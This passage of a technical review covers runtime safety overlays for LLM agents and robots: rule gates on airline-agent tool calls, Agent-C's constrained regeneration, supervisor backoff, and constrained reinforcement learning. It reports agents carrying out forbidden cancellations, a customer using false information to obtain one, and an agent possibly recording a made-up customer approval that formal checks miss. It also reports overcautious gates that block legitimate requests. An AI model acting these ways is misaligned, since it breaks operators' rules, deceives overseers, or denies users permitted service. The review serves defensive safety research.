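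Blocking helped because the airline's tools carried out any well-formed command, including cancellations that the airline's rules forbade. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. Success depends on the final state of the database, so a forbidden cancellation makes the task fail. A correct block therefore doesn't make the agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed, and it gives the agent a chance to do something else.

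In one task, similar to the refund request described earlier, a customer gave false information to get a cancellation. The agent with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without them. The gate read the booking date from the database, so the false information did not affect the outcome.

This also helps explain why the Verifier Tax study found no similar gain. Looking up "John Doe" breaks the rules, but the agent can still complete the task, as with the data leaks by office agents described earlier. Blocking the lookup therefore doesn't remove a cause of failure.

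#### How often gates fire and what they change

A gate can't improve a run in which it never fires. Reddy and colleagues therefore break down the gain as follows:

overall gain ≈ share of tasks where a gate fires × gain on those tasks

| Agent and tasks | Number of tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, a gate fired | 26 | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no gate fired | 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% |
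| GPT-5.2, a gate fired | 18 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no gate fired | 32 | 76.9% | 74.4% |

For GPT-4o-mini, gates fired on 52% of tasks and raised success on those tasks by 19.2 points, which accounts for 10.0 of the 12.4 points gained overall. The other 2.4 points came from tasks where no gate fired and may well be due to chance. If the gates fired on only 10% of a company's requests, with the same effect, the overall gain would be about two points. On eight tasks that the team picked because they often led to violations, the gain was 30 points.

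The newer GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes, and its overall success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The team treats this result as suggestive because they didn't repeat the experiment. Performance fell on three tasks in which gates fired, so gates tuned on one model may block too much with another.

Two further tests support the explanation. In the retail version of the benchmark, the tools already reject many forbidden changes, so gates should add little. Adding them lowered the number of successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that could be chance. In a general benchmark for tool use, the gate never fired in 200 tasks. Success was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it, so results can vary by 1.5 percentage points even when the gate does nothing.

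#### One precise gate and one faulty gate

The team also compared each block with a correct solution to the task. A block was justified if the correct solution avoided the blocked change, and false if the solution required it. This audit included a fifth gate that was not in the main experiment.

| Gate | Blocks | Justified | Precision | Change in success if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
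| Read before editing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage charges | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic-economy rules | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate blocked 40 changes that the customer's request required. Its code ran as written every time but didn't match the airline's policy. A successful overall result can hide a faulty rule like this, because the gains from a better gate outweigh the harm the faulty rule does.

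Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement. It was the only gate whose removal lowered success, but the drop was just two points, equal to one task out of 50. Another gate may catch some of the same errors, but the removal test alone doesn't show that this gate produced a 12-point gain.

A precise gate also doesn't guarantee a higher success rate. The passenger gate made no false blocks, yet the agent succeeded slightly more often without it. The difference may be chance, or the agent may have had no good alternative after a correct block. On one task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts.

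Some of the improvement may come from the wording of the refusals, since the gates gave specific reasons and the study did not test bare denials. The small effect of feedback in *LEANGUARD* suggests that wording is unlikely to explain the whole gain, although the two studies used different agents and rules. The team also wrote and tested the gates on the same set of tasks, so gates for a new set of requests might make more mistakes.

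### Generating a permitted call

An overlay can also make the model generate another call before the agent moves on. Agent-C, presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), works this way. Its rules can refer to earlier calls, their results and the current database. For example, the agent may read an order only after looking up the customer by email, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

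Suppose the agent tries to read the order without checking who the customer is. Agent-C handles the call in these steps:

1. The model generates the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C adds the proposed call to its record of the episode.
3. A solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all be true together, works out whether the agent could still finish without breaking a rule.
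4. If so, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards it and the model generates another, with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely.
5. If the model runs out of attempts, the agent receives an error message.

Here the replacement might be a call that looks up the customer by email. The agent doesn't need to interpret a refusal first, and the discarded call usually doesn't enter the conversation.

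With open models, Agent-C can return to the point where the tool call began and regenerate only that part, a form of *constrained decoding* (restricting a model's output while the model produces it). Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C resent the whole prompt until it got a permitted call or reached its limit.

Kamath and colleagues tested these two models on the τ-bench tasks. Their utility measure counts only tasks completed without breaking a rule, so it is a safe success rate.

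| | No violations: model alone | No violations: with Agent-C | Safe success: model alone | Safe success: with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

The abstract reports that GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its safe success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The compliance figure matches the average over all 199 tasks, including 34 in which the customer tried to get something forbidden. The safe success figures don't match the detailed results. No single mix of tasks would give both a level of 66% and a gain of 4.5 points, because the first would require mostly retail tasks and the second mostly airline tasks. Weighting the ordinary tasks equally gives a rise from 61.0% to 64.3%.

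Agent-C removed every recorded violation without lowering safe success, but completed tasks didn't rise by a similar amount. On the airline tasks, it eliminated violations from 30% of Sonnet 4.5's episodes, yet safe success rose by only 1.5 points. Most of those episodes ended as safe failures.

The benefit was clearer in tests where customers wanted something forbidden. Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful goal in 29.4% of the retail cases on its own and in none of them with Agent-C.

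#### Comparison with refusal alone

The team also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, the rule language described earlier. They set up AgentSpec to reject forbidden calls and return an error. With Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, safe success was 25.5% for the model alone, 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C. On airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, at 38.7% compared with 35.8%.

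This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating a new call, because the rules differed too. AgentSpec's rules missed some violations, and it kept Qwen3-32B compliant in only 84.1% of the ordinary retail episodes and 79.3% of the airline ones. A separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B used the same rules and changed only the method of generation:

| | Safe success, retail | Safe success, airline | Output tokens per model call, retail |
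|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | 42.1% | 39.3% | 359 |
| Sending the whole prompt again | 36.5% | 36.7% | 600 |

Both methods prevented every violation, so the difference in safe success came from how the model found an alternative, not from the rules or their enforcement. The checks took time. Ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

Agent-C's guarantee, like RoboGuard's, does not cover false information in its own records. Some actions require the customer's approval, which the agent records by calling a special tool. If the agent called that tool without the customer's agreement, the solver could not detect this, so a made-up approval could pass a formal check just as "John Doe" got past the database.

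### When past failures keep blocking the agent

Some overlays also block actions that have already failed, to avoid wasted effort. This can trap an agent if the first failure was temporary. Ziegler (2026) studied this in *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance*, using agents that had to find a file when given the wrong name or location. A supervisor, which she calls a governor, became stricter when it detected failed and repeated actions.

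The experiment was set up so that whenever the supervisor became stricter, the agent's next tool call might fail even if the call was correct. The supervisor recorded that failure, not its own refusals, against the action and could then block every attempt to repeat it. An agent that had found the right file might therefore never be allowed to open it, and would use up its remaining steps on blocked proposals.

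Ziegler's remedy was to make the supervisor back off after failures that it had caused. It keeps a running failure rate *r*, which it updates after each call that runs:

- new *r* = 0.7 × old *r* + 0.3, if the supervisor caused a failure
- new *r* = 0.7 × old *r*, otherwise

At each step, the supervisor intervenes with probability 1 − *kr*, or never if *kr* is above 1, where *k* sets the strength of the backoff. After one such failure, *r* is 0.3, so a supervisor with *k* = 3 intervenes 10% of the time. If the next call has no such failure, *r* falls to 0.21 and the probability rises to 37%.

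The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the harshest setting, with six tasks and eight runs of each:

| Backoff strength *k* | Chance of intervening after one such failure | Blocks per episode | Successes out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.6 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 55% | 2.4 | 24 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.3 | 36 |
| 6 | 0% | 0.1 | 34 |

Without the artificial failures, the success rate was 83% with or without backoff, so the middle setting restored most of the loss. Three tasks together rose from one success in 24 runs to 23, but another task fell from eight successes in eight runs to five. The two strongest settings differ by only two episodes, too few to show which is better.

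A simpler simulated agent, run 2,000 times on each of eight tasks, allowed more comparisons. It succeeded in 31% of runs with no supervisor and 88% with a supervisor that caused no failures. When the supervisor did cause failures, success dropped to 19%, worse than with no supervisor. Backoff raised success to 40%. A supervisor that intervened about as often, but at random, reached only 30%, so the timing of interventions mattered as well as the number.

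Ziegler imposed the failures deliberately and told the supervisor which ones it had caused. A real overlay would have to identify those failures itself, and the study doesn't show how often ordinary supervision breaks a tool call. She names limited retries and expiring memory as alternatives that still need testing.

Random backoff is unsuitable for safety rules, as is LogicGuard's deletion of rules that block too often. The overlay can instead keep a safety rule and recheck whether it still applies. For example, once a customer has supplied the right email address, a gate that reads the current record can allow the call it refused a minute earlier. That works only if the code recognises the correction. In the retail test by Reddy and colleagues, a coding error made gates block corrected calls that the tools would have accepted, which largely explains the small drop in success.

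## Learning under a hazard budget

The overlays described so far leave the planner as it is and correct what it proposes. A designer can also train the planner to propose fewer hazardous actions in the first place. Researchers usually treat this as a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each step has a hazard cost as well as a reward. In the version that *Safety Modulation* (2025) uses, a step that breaks a safety rule costs 1, and the problem is to

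maximise R(π) = E[Σ γ^*t* *r*ₜ] subject to C(π) = E[Σ γ^*t* *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

Here π is the policy, *r*ₜ and *c*ₜ are the reward and cost at step *t*, γ is the discount factor, and *d* is the budget. E is the average over the episodes the policy might produce.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most common method turns the budget into a penalty whose weight changes during training. It uses a formula called the Lagrangian:

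L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − *d*)

The weight λ, called the multiplier, is never negative. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust the policy to increase L, using the current multiplier.
2. Run the policy for some episodes, measure its average cost Ĉ, and change λ to max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − *d*)), where η is a small step size.

Training raises the penalty when the policy exceeds its hazard budget, so the next policy takes fewer risks, and lowers it when the policy stays below the budget, so the next policy can take more.

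Suppose the kitchen arm can follow a bold policy, which earns 10 points per episode with a hazard of 4, or a careful one, which earns 6 points with no hazard. The budget allows an average hazard of 1 per episode. If the arm uses the bold policy in a share *p* of episodes, its average hazard is 4*p* and its average reward is 6 + 4*p*. The best choice within the budget is *p* = 1/4, which earns an average of 7 points.

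The correct multiplier is the extra reward per extra unit of hazard, or (10 − 6) / (4 − 0) = 1. If the owner raised the budget from 1 to 1.5, the arm could earn 7.5. With a step size of 0.1, training would find this value as follows, starting from a multiplier of 0.95:

| Multiplier | Bold policy after penalty | Careful policy after penalty | Choice | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.2 | 6 | Bold | +0.3 |
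| 1.25 | 5.0 | 6 | Careful | −0.1 |
| 1.15 | 5.4 | 6 | Careful | −0.1 |
| 1.05 | 5.8 | 6 | Careful | −0.1 |

The multiplier is then back at 0.95 and the cycle repeats. Over a full cycle, the arm uses the bold policy a quarter of the time, as it should. But in any one round it is either bold or careful, so an engineer who stopped training after the first row would ship a robot with four times the permitted hazard cost. A neural network changes more gradually, but its hazard cost can still swing above and below the budget.

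### What a budget on the average permits

If each touch of the wine bottle counts as 1 toward the budget, the best mixture has about 100 touches in 100 episodes, all of them in the 25 bold ones. A policy that touched the bottle exactly once in every episode would average the same number of touches. The hazard rate per episode is 25% for the first policy and 100% for the second, yet both are within the budget.

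A hard constraint forbids both, so the arm could use only the careful policy. It would then earn 6 points per episode instead of 7, a loss that here comes from the stricter rule itself.

The discount factor makes the budget looser for late hazards. With γ = 0.99, a touch at step 200 counts as 0.13, so a budget of 1 would allow seven touches around then.

In theory, a budget of zero is a hard constraint, because costs cannot be negative, so the average is zero only if an episode with any cost has probability zero. In practice, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, measuring the average exactly would take infinitely many episodes. Its method guarantees, with high probability, that every policy tried during training keeps its true average cost within the budget, but not that every episode does.

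Rare but severe hazards are especially hard to measure. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and zero in the rest. Its average cost is 1, but there is a 61% chance that 50 test episodes will contain no hazard. If they contain none and the budget is 0.5, the update would lower the multiplier even though the true average cost is twice the budget.

Another option is to limit the expected cost of each step instead of the total. This is stricter, but the learner still has to discover any costs it doesn't already know. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) tests this on a small problem with a safe action and an unsafe one that sometimes leads to a state where every option exceeds the limit. The learner visited that state an average of 46.5 times before it learned to avoid the unsafe action. If the action leads there one time in five, that means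 about 230 unsafe choices. The violations then stopped, but a rule written in advance could have prevented them.

*SafeDojo* (2026) avoids real accidents during training by simulating the results of a robot model's actions. A video model predicts what the camera would see after each action and how hazardous that would be, and the robot model learns to keep the predicted hazard within a budget. The accuracy of these predictions limits how good the training can be.

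### From simulated locomotion to household robots

*Constrained Policy Optimization* introduced an alternative to the rising and falling penalty. It was the first general-purpose method to guarantee that a neural network policy would nearly meet its constraints after every training update. The guarantee relies on a proof that two policies whose choices differ little on average have similar expected rewards and costs. The method therefore considers only small updates and picks the one with the highest predicted reward that keeps predicted cost within the budget.

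Its tests used simulated walking robots. For large networks, the calculation relies on approximations, and *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) reports that these often produce updates that break the constraint. Training then needs extra steps to recover, which wastes data.

Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, gave researchers a common test for such methods. Its robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes, and the benchmark scores hazards separately from task reward.

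*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied Lagrangian training to a vision-language-action model. The robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both in simulated houses. Each violation added 1 to its hazard total, such as hitting an obstacle that had gone out of view, knocking over fragile objects near the target, or touching a hot stove.

The team compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, an earlier method that trained mainly for task success, and with a variant called FLaRe-RS, which appears to add fixed penalties to the reward. Each cell gives the task success rate, followed by the average hazard cost per episode:

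| Method | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

SafeVLA reduced hazard costs, summed over the three tasks, by 83.58%. The paper also reports a relative gain of 3.85% in task success, or about three percentage points on average. FLaRe-RS, which uses a fixed penalty, had higher costs and lower success than SafeVLA on every task. This supports an adjustable penalty over a fixed one, although a different fixed weight might have done better.

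The remaining costs are hard to interpret because they are averages. Each violation adds at least 1 to an episode's cost, so an average of 0.372 on the pick-up task means that at most 37.2% of episodes contained a violation. The safe success rate was therefore at least 55.6%. On the other two tasks the average cost is above 1, so every episode could have contained a violation.

The budget SafeVLA had to meet is also unclear. The paper's problem definition includes a limit for each type of cost, but its training formula omits these limits. Taken literally, the formula sets every budget to zero, so the multipliers could never fall. The formula is probably incomplete.

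*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that Lagrangian training often leaves some violations or makes a robot too cautious. It instead learns from camera images whether the robot can still avoid a violation. While the robot can, training optimizes for reward. When the robot nears the point where it no longer could, training optimizes for recovery instead, so no single weight has to balance reward against hazard. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA had 57% lower hazard costs than SafeVLA and a task success rate 13 percentage points higher. Some of SafeVLA's remaining failures and hazards therefore seem to come from how it was trained, not from an unavoidable conflict between safety and the task.

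Hu and colleagues object that such training treats safety as a soft objective and doesn't enforce any limits when the robot is running. The first objection is a little unfair, because the penalty rises when the robot exceeds its budget, whereas a fixed penalty would not. The second is correct, because the multiplier exists only during training.

### Learning caution from demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write down the hazard costs, but a person can show the robot how to do the task safely. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. A person drove the robot in these demonstrations and never broke a rule. The learning agents had access to the task reward but not the hazard costs, and had no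 stated budget.

SafeQIL is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward (the Q-value) of taking a given action in a given state. A second network estimates how closely a state resembles those in the demonstrations. The agent gets the normal reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. In unfamiliar states, SafeQIL also lowers any Q-value that exceeds an estimate based on a matching demonstration. This encourages the agent to return to familiar states.

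In one task, the robot had to stay within boundaries. SAC is an ordinary learning method with no safety constraint, and the other methods all learned from the demonstrations:

| | Reward | Hazard cost | Reward kept | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 58.81 | 392.20 | – | – |
| ICRL | 8.21 | 34.07 | 14% | 91% |
| SAC-GAIL | 11.89 | 33.95 | 20% | 91% |
| SafeQIL | 27.06 | 29.28 | 46% | 92% |
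| VICRL | 26.29 | 5.49 | 45% | 99% |
| Human demonstrator | 24.28 | 0 | 41% | 100% |

ICRL and SAC-GAIL each cut hazard costs by 91% but kept only 14% and 20% of the reward. A person earned 24.28 without breaking any rules, so the rules alone don't explain why ICRL earned only 8.21, especially since it still had a hazard cost of 34. At least 16 points of ICRL's loss came from how it learned, but this estimate is rough because its rewards varied widely between its three training runs and the person may have had a better view of the scene than the agent.

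In the other three tasks, the human also earned a higher reward than SafeQIL with no hazards, while SafeQIL's hazard costs ranged from 34 to 70. In a task that involved pushing an object, the human earned 7.46 and even the unconstrained SAC agent earned only 1.50, so the safety rules were clearly not the reason the agents did worse than the human.

Most methods got worse when Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four and eight times as many demonstrations on two of the tasks. They suspect that the demonstrator's driving style changed between recording sessions, so the agents were learning from inconsistent examples.

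### Can safe examples replace the overlay?

The agents in that study also explored on their own, which could have led them into hazards that the demonstrations avoided. Robot models such as π0.5 often learn by pure imitation, without a reward that could lead them to depart from the demonstrations. But *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that imitation only reproduces demonstrated behaviour and does not enforce safety while the robot is running.

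*ActSafeGuard* (September 2026) tests this most directly. Every demonstration stayed within the position limits, yet π0.5 met them on only 51.42% of steps and Fast-WAM on 22.99%. The demonstrations also met the speed limits, but π0.5 met both sets of limits on only 48.09% of steps and Fast-WAM on 20.01%.

These rates may overstate the hazard. A step counts as safe only if all 12 arm joints are within their limits. If the joints were independent, a rate of 51.42% would mean that each joint was within its limits about 95% of the time. The limits were also set at the most extreme values in the demonstrations, and in the shoe task, seven of the joints had a limit at zero. Zero is probably the resting position, in which case the slightest error in one direction would put a motionless joint outside its limits.

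Many of the violations may therefore have been tiny and harmless. Even so, the test shows why imitation can't guarantee compliance with a limit. Ordinary imitation training penalises an error by its size, so an error of a hundredth of a radian counts the same on either side of the limit, even if crossing it would mean hitting a wine bottle.

#### Enforcing limits inside the model

ActSafeGuard's solution is to build the limits into flow matching, the process by which both models refine random numbers into actions. The safeguard works as follows:

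1. It starts with random numbers that are already within the limits.
2. In each round, the model proposes a change to the action.
3. The safeguard calculates what fraction of that change would bring the action to the nearest limit.
4. If the whole change fits, the safeguard applies it. Otherwise, it applies only that fraction.

Suppose the first joint is at 0.8 radians with a limit of 1.0, and the model proposes adding 0.4 to it and 0.2 to a second joint. Only half of the first change fits, so the safeguard halves both, and the joints move by 0.2 and 0.1. Every round starts and ends within the limits, so the finished action is within them too.

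Projection would instead stop the first joint at its limit and let the second make its full movement. Scaling keeps the direction the model chose, but if the first joint is already at its limit and the model keeps pushing it outward, the fraction is zero and neither joint moves.

The model therefore has to learn to change direction, so ActSafeGuard keeps the scaling active during training. The training calculation reflects that pushing harder against a limit has no effect, so the model learns to move along the limit instead. When the team removed this information from training, success on the shoe task with position and speed limits fell from 98% to 3%, even though every action still met the limits. On a cup task with only position limits, success fell from 97% to 95%. Speed limits may explain the difference because, when they apply, the safeguard scales a joint's whole series of planned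 movements together, and one movement that is too fast can hold back all the others.

The team compared ActSafeGuard with two methods that leave training unchanged. One projects the action back within the limits during each round, and the other clips the finished actions. All three met the limits on every step. The ranges below show average task success under the two sets of limits:

| | No safeguard | Projection | Clipping | ActSafeGuard |
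|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75.25% | 74.75–76.25% | 76.75–77.25% | 80.25–81.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 83.25% | 75.5–76.25% | 79.5–81.75% | 82–83% |

Enforcing the limits reduced task success very little, except when projection was used with Fast-WAM. Unsurprisingly so, because the limits came from successful demonstrations and every task was possible within them. ActSafeGuard had the highest average of the three for both models, but each average covers only 400 episodes, so its lead over simple clipping could be due to chance. In an even smaller test, with a physical robot arm guiding a ball along a track, π0.5 succeeded in four of five attempts without the safeguard and all five with it.

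ActSafeGuard also needs someone to specify the limits, either from knowledge of the task or from demonstrations. In the simulated tests, those limits covered only joint angles and speeds, so an arm could obey all of them and still knock over the wine bottle.

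## Training the planner with the rules in force

In ActSafeGuard, the robot model learned to work within its limits because they were active during training. With any overlay, a designer can either train the planner without it and add it when the robot goes into service, or keep it on from the first training episode so that the planner learns from what happens after each intervention.

Suppose a bottle stands between the kitchen arm's gripper and the mug. The direct path earns 10 points but passes too close to the bottle, the detour earns 8, and waiting earns nothing. The overlay replaces the direct path with waiting. A planner trained without the overlay rates the direct path highest, so it keeps proposing that path and the arm keeps waiting. If the overlay is active during training, proposing the direct path earns nothing, so the planner learns to take the detour.

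Interventions can also move a robot into positions it never reached in training, as when AEGIS steered the gripper around an obstacle and π0.5 could not get back to its task. If the overlay is on during training, the planner can learn from those positions too.

### Adding the filter late

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using simulated four-legged robots. Two robots start at opposite ends of a small field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, so nearly every win is a safe success. In an asymmetric version, one robot attacks a line and the other defends it.

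The team first trained a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained a playing policy with the filter on and kept it on for the matches. They call this method S2C. For comparison, they trained four policies without the filter, each discouraging violations in a different way: ending the episode, subtracting a fixed penalty, or enforcing a hazard budget by one of two methods. Each of these four played matches both without a filter and with S2C's filter. Every row below covers 31,200 games per version, and each cell gives the share of games won, then the share without a violation.

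| Policy | Symmetric game | Attack and defence |
|---|---|---|
| S2C: filter in training and matches | 76.5% / 90.0% | 77.5% / 87.9% |
| Episode ends: no filter | 56.0% / 84.2% | 68.1% / 69.7% |
| Episode ends: filter added late | 51.3% / 87.6% | 46.0% / 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty: no filter | 52.8% / 75.9% | 51.4% / 68.9% |
| Fixed penalty: filter added late | 53.5% / 89.2% | 41.6% / 76.6% |
| Constrained policy optimization: no filter | 37.6% / 65.3% | 22.3% / 46.9% |
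| Constrained policy optimization: filter added late | 40.5% / 84.3% | 30.6% / 71.4% |
| Lagrangian penalty: no filter | 37.2% / 69.1% | 63.0% / 67.6% |
| Lagrangian penalty: filter added late | 44.6% / 91.5% | 49.5% / 75.7% |

The late filter made the robots safer in seven of the eight comparisons, but it lowered the win rate in four. The worst case was in the attack-and-defence game, where the filter cut the win rate of the policy trained by ending episodes from 68.1% to 46.0% without making the robots any safer.

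In the symmetric game, the Lagrangian policy with the late filter was about as safe as S2C, but its win rate was 32 percentage points lower. The rules and the filter were the same, so the gap comes from the planners. But the late filter can account for only part of the gap, because the Lagrangian policy was already a weak player without a filter.

Wu and colleagues explain that the policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them. The drop in wins fits this explanation, but they do not report intervention rates, which would test it directly.

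S2C was also tested on a real robot against a human opponent, with ten trials as attacker and ten as defender. It reached the line in seven of its ten attacks, and the best of the other policies did so in five. One of the other policies defended without any violations by keeping away from the human, but it never stopped an attack. These tests left out the late-filter versions, so they do not help settle when to add the filter.

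### What the learner records

After an intervention, the proposed and executed actions differ, so the designer has to decide what the learner should record. Krasowski and colleagues describe four options. Suppose the proposed action moves the arm towards the bottle at 0.3 m/s and the overlay cuts the speed to 0.1 m/s.

- **The proposed action.** The learner records 0.3 m/s, together with the reward the arm earned at 0.1 m/s. Proposals of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 m/s all produce the same movement and the same reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer the permitted one.
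- **The proposed action with a penalty.** The record is the same, except that the designer subtracts a fixed amount or one that grows with the size of the correction. The learner then has a reason to avoid interventions.
- **The executed action.** The learner records 0.1 m/s and its reward. This is an accurate account of what that speed does, but it contains nothing about the proposal of 0.3 m/s.
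- **Both.** The learner records the penalised proposal and the executed action as two separate experiences.

Recording the executed action is a problem for *on-policy* algorithms such as PPO, which require training data that reflect the planner's current choices. The overlay may choose an action that the planner would almost never have picked. *Off-policy* algorithms such as TD3 can learn from actions regardless of how they were chosen.

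Krasowski and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated drone that had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The table shows results after training, with the overlay still on. Each cell gives the reward, where closer to zero is better, and the share of steps in which the overlay intervened. This version of PPO chose from a list of actions. "Replacement" means the overlay substituted a random safe action.

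| What the learner recorded | PPO, replacement | PPO, projection | TD3, replacement | TD3, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.13 / 2% | −0.34 / 46% | −0.19 / 12% | −0.25 / 26% |
| Proposed action with a penalty | −0.11 / 0% | −0.24 / 2% | −0.21 / 13% | −0.22 / 26% |
| Executed action | −0.42 / 82% | −0.44 / 74% | −0.18 / 7% | −0.21 / 28% |
| Both | −0.38 / 32% | −0.35 / 16% | −0.21 / 6% | −0.21 / 28% |

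With PPO, recording only the executed action worked very badly. The trained planner still needed correcting in most steps, as one would expect if its records contained no penalty for the blocked proposals. With TD3, the choice of what to record made little difference to the reward. Averaged over the five algorithms in the study, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions.

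Using a penalty again means choosing its weight, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning than theirs did. But a badly chosen weight does less damage here than in a system that relies on the penalty alone, because the overlay still enforces the rule. If the weight is too low, the planner needs frequent correction, and if it is too high, the planner may keep the arm away from the mug.

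### Masking, replacement and projection compared

The same study also compares masking, replacement and projection as ways to enforce a rule. It tests them on the drone and on a pendulum that the planner has to balance upright, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three methods use the same precomputed set of safe states.

None of the guarded planners broke the rule, during training or afterwards. Without an overlay, three of the five algorithms had violation rates of 94% to 96% on the drone task. The guarded planners also received higher rewards at the start of training and converged at least as fast.

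The drone results below are for learners that recorded the proposed action:

| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| *Average* | *−0.19* | *−0.25* | *−0.25* |

Replacement did best on average but had the top result with only two of these four algorithms. It also beat projection with the fifth algorithm, SAC, scoring −0.15 against projection's −0.20.

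Krasowski and colleagues suggest several reasons for this ranking but did not test them separately. Projection leaves the drone at the edge of the safe region, where fewer safe actions may be available at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, there can be almost no safe actions left. Small numerical errors also sometimes made the projection problem unsolvable, so the system needed a backup.

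Random replacement avoids that edge and makes the learner try the whole range of safe actions. If this variety helps, a fixed fallback action should do worse. It did with three algorithms (−0.34 for PPO with discrete actions, −0.26 for TD3 and −0.21 for SAC), but it did better with continuous PPO. Krasowski and colleagues also cite an energy-management study in which a fixed fallback outperformed random safe actions.

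Masking suffered from a crude approximation. For continuous actions, the method shrinks the planner's range of actions to fit the safe range, but both ranges must have the same centre. Suppose the arm can move at up to 1 m/s in either direction, but may approach the bottle at no more than 0.1 m/s. If movement towards the bottle is positive, the safe range is −1 to 0.1 m/s. To keep the centre at zero, the mask has to use −0.1 to 0.1 m/s, so the arm also has to back away at no more than a tenth of its normal top speed, even though the rule allows a fast retreat.

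PPO with a list of actions shows how much an overlay can lower the reward even when following the rule does not. Without an overlay, it ended up hovering with a reward of −0.11 and no violations, so good performance and full compliance were compatible. With projection and the proposed action recorded, the reward was −0.34. Random replacement with a penalty matched the result without an overlay.

The ranking may not hold for a robot arm. A hovering drone only has to stay where it is, so a random safe action does little harm as long as the planner corrects it soon. In a kitchen, a random safe action could move the gripper away from the mug and undo several seconds of progress.

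### Blending instead of switching

Replacement and projection change nothing until a proposal fails the check, and then step in abruptly. Cao and colleagues argue that this makes learning harder. Many different unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action, so the learner cannot tell which of them was closest to being acceptable. Their system, AutoSafe, mixes the planner's action with that of a safe controller:

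executed action = (1 − λ) × planner's action + λ × safe action

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger increases. If the planner proposes 0.3 m/s towards the bottle and the safe controller would back away at 0.1 m/s, an equal blend moves the arm forward at 0.1 m/s. Raising the proposal to 0.4 m/s would move it at 0.15 m/s, so a change in the proposal still changes the outcome and the learner gets useful feedback. The equal blend also halves the random variation in the planner's actions, which reduces exploration near the bottle.

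AutoSafe uses the smallest λ that keeps the estimated chance of an unsafe action within a set tolerance. Let μ be the average safety margin of the planner's possible actions, σ the standard deviation of that margin, and *m* the margin of the safe action. Then

λ = (βσ − μ) / (*m* − μ + βσ)

limited to values between 0 and 1. The number β depends on the tolerance and is about 2 for a risk of 2.3%. With μ and σ both at 2 centimetres and *m* at 10, λ is (4 − 2) / (10 − 2 + 4), or one sixth. Once the planner's average margin reaches 4 centimetres, λ is zero and the planner has full control.

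The formula assumes that the margin changes linearly between the two actions, which may not be true around an obstacle. If the planner steers left of the bottle and the safe controller steers right, an equal blend heads straight for it. A case like this would need a hard override, which AutoSafe also allows.

Cao and colleagues report that learning was steady, safety was similar to that of standard filters, and task performance matched or exceeded that of other safe-learning methods in simulation. They also trained a physical cart to balance a pole.

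### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

The drone results show that an overlay can leave a planner worse off, but not that it must. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect filter does not lower the best performance a planner can eventually reach while obeying the rule.

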